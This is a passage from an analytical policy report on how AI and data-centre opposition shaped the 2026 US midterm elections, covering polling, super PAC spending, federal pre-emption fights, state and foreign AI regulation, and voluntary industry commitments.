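Eight of the nine Republicans lost, whether AI groups had spent money for them or against them. This is what one would expect if party mattered far more than AI money, and it is why a super PAC's win rate is weak evidence of its influence. White notes that the main crypto network boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Loss rates in close races can make spending look less effective than it was, because most of these candidates were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans.

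South Carolina provides the best evidence that AI affected the elections. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and ran advertisements accusing her of caring more about promoting Trump's data centre than about living costs. AI groups spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million on Graham. Andrews won even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats also won in Kansas, which Trump had carried by 16 points and where AI groups spent very little. The only AI advertisement White describes in Kansas promoted the technology and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

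Democrats talked about data centres far more than the AI super PACs did. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) describes a Texas advertisement that opened with someone asking a chatbot about electricity.

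### How data centres became unpopular

Americans were still fairly evenly divided on data centres in September 2025, when 44% supported having one nearby, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Opposition rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to Annenberg polls cited in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Residents complained about noise, water use, falling property values and electricity bills.

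Other polls also found majority opposition, but they differ on its size. Gallup found that about 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that 57% opposed one in their community, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion*. Opposition is unlikely to have fallen that much while Annenberg was finding growing opposition, so the gap probably comes from differences in the questions and samples.

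Some towns restricted data centres before the November elections. Residents of Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban with over 86% of the vote (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Ohio had 125 local moratoriums by the election (Rogelberg, 2026). In at least one case the opposition turned violent. California Insider's *AI data centers top of mind for voters as midterms approach* reports that an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre said someone shot at his home and left a note reading "no data centers".

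### What the local votes decided

In November, voters limited data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 measures, of which the restrictive side won 46. Both counts include 21 Ohio measures, so the extra six were elsewhere. The counts probably differ because they define the measures differently, since Ballotpedia's list includes a Kansas measure about battery storage. Neither count includes statewide votes.

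Across Lundry's 47 measures, the restrictive side received 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters voted to overturn the council's decision to rezone about 546 acres for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

The wording of the measures affected the results. In ten advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres at all, an average of 81% voted against them. Five measures that only changed planning procedures, without mentioning data centres, averaged 51% support. The only measure to fail was one of these five, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects. They may have been objecting to more bureaucracy rather than supporting data centres.

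These towns are not a random sample of the country. Most places vote on data centres because a company wants to build one or because residents fear that one will. Still, the result is close to national opinion. In the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed one.

### Did AI "boosters" lose more often?

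Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy from 1, a sceptic, to 5, a booster. By the morning after the election, it had counted 15 defeated House Republicans, of whom 13 were boosters. That is 87%, but the figure means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which Newsweek does not give. If losing had nothing to do with AI, the chance of finding at least 13 boosters among 15 losers would depend on that share:

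| Boosters among all House Republicans | Chance of at least 13 among 15 losers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% |

The result would be surprising if 60% of House Republicans were boosters, but not if 80% were. Newsweek's party averages do not show which figure is closer. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on the other four topics. Republicans as a group therefore leaned towards building data centres, so any wave against Republicans would remove many boosters.

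An even better comparison would be with Republicans in competitive seats, but Newsweek gives no figure for them either. Members in safe seats rarely lose, whatever they think of AI. Five of the 13 boosters (Gabe Evans, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, Ryan Mackenzie, Rob Bresnahan and Scott Perry) won by less than two points in 2024, so even a small national swing against Republicans would have unseated them. To show an AI effect, Newsweek would have to find that boosters lost more often than sceptics in similarly close seats.

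The count was also incomplete. Michigan's Bill Huizenga, for example, lost a race that was still undecided when Newsweek published. NBC projected 258 seats for Democrats, over 40 more than they won in 2024, which suggests many other results were missing.

Newsweek's Senate figures are wrong. It says that "two of the five" defeated Republican incumbents, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. The 60% seems to include Graham, whom Newsweek counts for her AI donations, not her score. One of the two boosters, Ashley Hinson, was a House member running for an open Senate seat, so Husted is the only defeated senator Newsweek names with a booster score. The incumbents who lost in the seven states that changed hands were Husted, Graham, Collins and Marshall, so the proportion of boosters by score is one in four.

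### How much did voters care?

Polls differ widely on how much data centres matter to voters. Most of these figures come from Lundry's comparison. OpenAI paid for the survey by the polling firm TrueDot.

| Poll | What voters said about data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
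| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | about 25% |
| TrueDot | Most important issue in their vote | 3% |

The two TrueDot figures for influence come from a survey experiment. TrueDot asked one random half of the sample how much data centres had influenced their vote. It first gave the other half the option of saying that data centres had not influenced their vote at all, and the share reporting an influence was 24 points lower in that half. OpenAI has an interest in data centres seeming unimportant, but its funding can't easily explain a gap between two random halves of one sample. The exit poll's 56% therefore probably overstates how many votes the issue influenced.

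Other issues mattered well above AI and data centres to voters. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. About four in ten voters told the AP that their vote for Congress was meant to oppose Trump, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

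A less important issue can still decide a close race. Brown won Ohio by about five points, so he would have lost if around 2.5% of voters had switched from him to Husted. If only 3% of Ohioans had data centres as their top issue, five in six of them would have had to switch parties over it to decide the race, which is hard to believe. But 23% of voters nationally called AI and data centres crucial. If the same was true in Ohio, only one in nine of those voters would have had to switch, which is quite possible, especially in a state with more than 200 data centres.

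It is much harder to argue that AI decided control of Congress. On NBC's projection, Democrats could have won 40 fewer House seats and still had a majority. They needed a net gain of four Senate seats and flipped at least seven, so they could have won the Senate without either Ohio or South Carolina.

Opposing data centres also doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans opposed a local data centre too and still predominantly voted Republican. A voter's party may also influence their opinion of data centres. In a poll early in 2026, half of Americans supported building more data centres, but support fell when the question presented them as part of Trump's plans, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*.

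Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, which weakens the case that the issue won Democrats the election. Reason suggests that so many Republicans had also turned against data centres that the issue no longer set the parties apart. Texas governor Greg Abbott, for instance, had changed course before losing to a Democrat who promised to halt new approvals. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to use the message, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of whether it worked.

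### Are people against AI or against the power bill?

Most opposition to data centres seems to be about their local effects. In the TrueDot survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry, ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill.

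Those surveys mentioned electricity bills in their questions. When researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, according to the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo. Electricity may matter less to people than the surveys that list it suggest, although one of the quality-of-life answers quoted in the article also mentions energy.

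The best evidence that location matters comes from New Jersey, where Stockton University found that 40% of voters opposed data centres nationally, 52% opposed them in the state and 65% opposed one in their own town. Someone who objected only to AI would have no reason to care where the computers were, so the 25-point difference must come largely from local worries.

Distrust of AI is still part of the opposition to data centres. People who think AI will take their jobs have less reason to accept higher bills to pay for it. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, about two-thirds of adults opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, while 57% called AI bad for society. So at least 9% of adults opposed data centres without calling AI bad, but nearly everyone who called AI bad may also have opposed data centres.

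Many voters also resented having no say. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. This resentment is closer to distrust of AI's leaders than to fear of the technology, because in both cases people object to others making decisions for them.

### Rival readings of the result

The industry's accounts differ because its two lobbies wanted different outcomes. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although much of its support came from an AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The survey his company paid for suggests an explanation more comfortable for the industry, that voters were worried about prices and hardly thought about data centres.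 Lundry largely agrees, and calls the election an "affordability election" in which data centres were the visible part.

Critics of the industry see the result as a revolt against AI itself. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) describes it as voters fighting back against tech oligarchs. Two organisers who canvassed in several states report in In These Times (*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*) that voters talked about utility bills, lost jobs and surveillance by immigration agents. Canvassers hear from many people, but they choose which neighbourhoods to visit and which subjects to raise.

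A wave against Republicans can't explain one of the organisers' examples. In Los Angeles, the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez, whom they describe as pro-tech, lost to a progressive in what one news outlet called an "AI proxy battle". Supporters of both candidates could dislike Trump equally, so party and presidential approval mattered much less there. But candidates from the same party differ in many other ways, and a single race can't show that AI was the reason Gomez lost.

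Lundry's reading fits the national polls better, but the critics are right that AI companies have become a liability for politicians. Leading the Future seems to have reached the same conclusion. According to the organisers, it cut its spending weeks before the vote because its support might hurt the candidates it wanted to help.

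## Do governments and companies act on public worries about AI?

Public worry about AI has changed what American politicians promise, and it may have made it politically harder to override state AI laws, but it has produced few binding rules on the things people fear most. Congress, for example, has passed no law to slow the replacement of workers, and most of what AI companies have offered the public is voluntary.

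### What people want from government

About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers, Labow reports. Democrats and Republicans gave similar weight to both goals and to promoting innovation, but they disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

Neither party has won much confidence on AI. Only 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could be trusted. People who trust neither party have no obvious way to vote for stricter rules, but they are a large group for either party to win over.

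Survey respondents can call every goal important, so a list of priorities doesn't show what they would give up. Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) asked 3,128 adults to choose between rules and speed. Eighty per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules.

Time's *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows* (2024) reports that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to make the US the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it offered national security as well as safety. The poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for regulation.

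Gallup's result is more reliable, but Gallup didn't mention a rival country in its question. Support for slower AI development might fall if China took the lead, much as opposition to autonomous weapons fell when Gallup asked people to suppose other countries had them first.

### Why a majority may not get its way

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied corporate takeover rules in several rich countries, a subject that few voters followed. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because they understood the subject better than legislators did and much of the work took place in expert committees that journalists ignored. But executive pay made headlines, so politicians could gain votes by opposing managers on it.

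If AI policy works the same way, companies will probably do well while the public pays little attention to the issue and lose some of the fights that voters notice. They will probably also try to move decisions into technical committees, and regain influence there once public attention fades.

Other research supports the claim about salience. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with policy on 39 issues and found that American states followed the majority only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. But *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) found that, across nearly 1,800 proposed policies, average citizens had almost no influence after controlling for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests.

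That conclusion is probably too strong. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) showed in *When Do the Rich Win?* that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the same policies, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the disagreements. AI may be one of the subjects they disagree on, since richer Americans are more hopeful about it.

The AI industry also differs from Culpepper's managers because it is split over regulation. Anthropic has backed some rules that its competitors oppose, so a new rule is not always a defeat for business.

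### Five attempts to override the states

Federal pre-emption, where federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, is a good test of Culpepper's account because the industry has repeatedly sought it as AI has become more prominent.

| Date | Proposal | Federal duties offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year halt to enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | None | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
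| November–December 2025 | New attempt, aimed at the annual defence bill | Little or none | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws | None | Opponents contest it |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan draft with a three-year override | A federal framework for AI | Democrats split |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with uniform national standards | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments for large developers | Not law before the elections |

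The first defeat doesn't fit the account well. Few voters were following AI policy in July 2025, so the companies should have won, but they lost because they had organised opponents. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing powers, and child-safety groups and musicians lobbied against the measure. Politicians may have known that the public was on their side, but voters did little to force the result.

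*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new wording within five months. Congress has to pass a defence bill every year, and few members want to vote against the whole bill, so it is a good place for an unpopular measure. Trump's order in December then avoided a vote altogether. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since that month, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

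The 2026 proposals to preempt state AI laws offered more in return to defenders of those laws. The June draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws for three years, and one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Within a week, a leading House Democrat undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes the party as divided between compromise and sweeping regulation.

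The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would scale developers' duties to their size and require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Moving from a ten-year halt with nothing in return to national audits is a real concession. Rising public concern probably contributed, but the sponsors also needed Democratic votes and would have needed them whatever the level of concern.

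Public concern alone did not make Congress act quickly. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing in September to regulate AI but doubted they would do it soon. In the Senate's last week before the elections, the only plausible measure was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

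### What the states have done

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The laws cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's September 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

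This is much milder than the bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a year earlier, which would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill, and Newsom then asked experts to help design a replacement. Public support for regulation may have ensured that California passed a law, but the experts and companies may have had more say over its contents.

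State employment laws also don't address the main public worry, job losses. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to tell workers when it influences decisions such as hiring. In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped California employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. Both measures deal with how employers use AI to judge workers, and neither limits how many workers an employer may replace.

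### "I will never stifle the growth"

ABC News reports that Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". Yet on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the elections, he invited the industry's leaders to the White House for a meeting meant to address Americans' fears. He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called it "almost like a constitution".

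The accord's four voluntary steps include strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had already promised to. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Earlier that day, Trump had rejected calls for "guardrails" and said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

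Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that the force will keep the United States in the lead and coordinate the government's contacts with consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

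All this suggests that public opinion had become too strong for the White House to ignore, but not strong enough to make it impose a rule. Culpepper's account doesn't quite predict this outcome, because it treats an issue's prominence as a threat to business, and here the companies met that threat by offering to supervise themselves.

### After the elections

Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). AI has since become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to ask for a plan they could start on their first day. In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he calls for outside evaluation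 of AI models and clear rules on companies' accountability, and asks Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI without people in control.

Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) describes regulation as a key part of his campaign. Politicians are now competing over who would regulate AI better, as expected with a prominent issue, although only Democratic senators vote in this contest.

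Hickenlooper wants a select committee partly because it would keep a "constant spotlight" on AI, which in Culpepper's terms would stop the subject from becoming quiet again. The last attempt at broad legislation, in 2023, was less public. Schumer, then majority leader, held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Executives including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended, and no comprehensive law followed. Secrecy is only one possible reason for that failure, since the parties also disagreed about what to do.

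Any new bill would have difficulty getting enough votes. Hickenlooper puts the Democrats' Senate seats at 56 at most, and NBC projected that they would have at least 258 in the House.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 32 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

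Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light rules. Cato itself prefers such rules, but the balance of votes in Congress supports the prediction. An audit requirement looks like the most likely compromise, because Trump and the companies have already accepted audits in principle.

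Investors seem to expect public opinion to matter. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Shareholders may have feared higher taxes or stricter competition law as well as AI rules.

### Brussels retreats and Beijing picks its battles

The European Union passed the world's broadest AI law in 2024, then postponed much of it in 2026. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides on loans, were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

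In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. They reasonably pointed out that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. But companies also had a large part in writing those standards, and few voters have heard of the main committee responsible. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies.

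The EU became stricter on a subject that voters had noticed, roughly as Culpepper would predict. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, after public anger over such images made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI.

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they do respond to some complaints. In 2020 a magazine article about delivery riders spread widely online. It described how apps set such tight deadlines that riders broke traffic laws. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) examines how such public anger affected national rules. Since 2022 these rules have required companies that manage workers by algorithm to protect the workers' pay, rest and safety.

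An experiment suggests that officials listen partly because they worry about protest. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third answered an ordinary request, and considerably more answered when the writer hinted at collective protest. However, the government can choose which complaints to act on. The rules that protect riders also require algorithms to promote approved values, and citizens can't vote against that requirement.

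China has also softened rules for its companies. A draft in April 2023 would have made chatbot developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and academics objected, the final version required developers only to take effective measures to improve the data.

### Promises and binding commitments

Companies have responded to public worry with pledges, training programmes, advertising and lobbying. The most important part of a pledge is what happens if the company breaks it.

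| Commitment | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | None in the text; Trump calls it "morally binding" |
| Microsoft's promise in January 2026 to cover its data centres' full electricity costs | Bad publicity, unless a regulator adopts it |
| Ohio rule of 2025 that new large data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve | The utility can bill them even if they use less |
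| California's frontier AI law | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

A company's public promise can have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue American companies that deceive customers, so a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor could face a lawsuit. But a company can also withdraw its promise, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

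In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 pledges, based on what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, but the public can't check that work and so can't credit them for it.

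The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. After a leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies tried to restore trust with a programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the programme's members then improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. The programme had no penalties at the time. The AI accord has the advantage of outside auditors, but the companies will pay them, and the accord sets no penalty for a bad report.

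Help for workers is small compared with the displacement forecast. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would give schools, colleges and charities $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to teach people about AI. If all of it went to the 15 million American workers whom Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace, each would receive about $270. The programme may well teach useful skills, but it can't replace lost pay.

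Lobbying sometimes contradicts what executives tell the public. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had argued against classing its general-purpose models as high-risk while its chief executive toured the world calling for regulation. A company can consistently want some rules and oppose others, but voters heard mainly about the rules OpenAI wanted.

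### Does public pressure make AI policy better?

The best argument for public pressure is that companies behave better when they expect politicians to act. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, even without new laws. They concluded that companies cleaned up partly to avoid regulation. Similarly, the AI industry and its allies moved within a year from seeking a ban on state rules to signing an accord on outside audits.

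Public pressure can also correct the bias of quiet politics. Engineers know more than voters about how to test a model, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a town or a workforce should accept. Ohio's electricity rule is a good example of specialists working out how to meet a goal set by the public. Residents complained about their bills, and regulators found a way to make data centres bear more of the cost.

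Public fear can also lead to harmful policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany closed reactors early with broad public support. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that the coal power that replaced them caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Moratoriums on data centres could also fail, though with less deadly results. They may protect a town's water and electricity, but they do little to address fears about jobs or human control, because a company can train the same model elsewhere.

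Rules can also be too weak to do what their supporters want. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish bias audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software counts, and they have an interest in reading its definitions narrowly. Because employers have this discretion, the researchers could not tell how many were breaking the law.

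The other main objection is that regulation will hand China the lead in AI. Trump told reporters in September that the race would have no "second place". Regulation can slow innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that after the EU's privacy law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Such rules burden small developers most, which is a good reason to exempt them, as the FRONTIER Act partly does.

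The objection is weak against audits and incident reports, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. China also regulates its companies, requiring a security assessment before they release public chatbots. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper wants the United States to race China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

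The objection is much stronger against a ban on recursive self-improvement. If AI research by AI systems speeds up progress as much as its supporters hope, a country that banned it alone could quickly fall behind. An agreement with China would remove most of that risk if each side could check the other's laboratories. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed only to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and Trump asked why the United States should do more while it was ahead.
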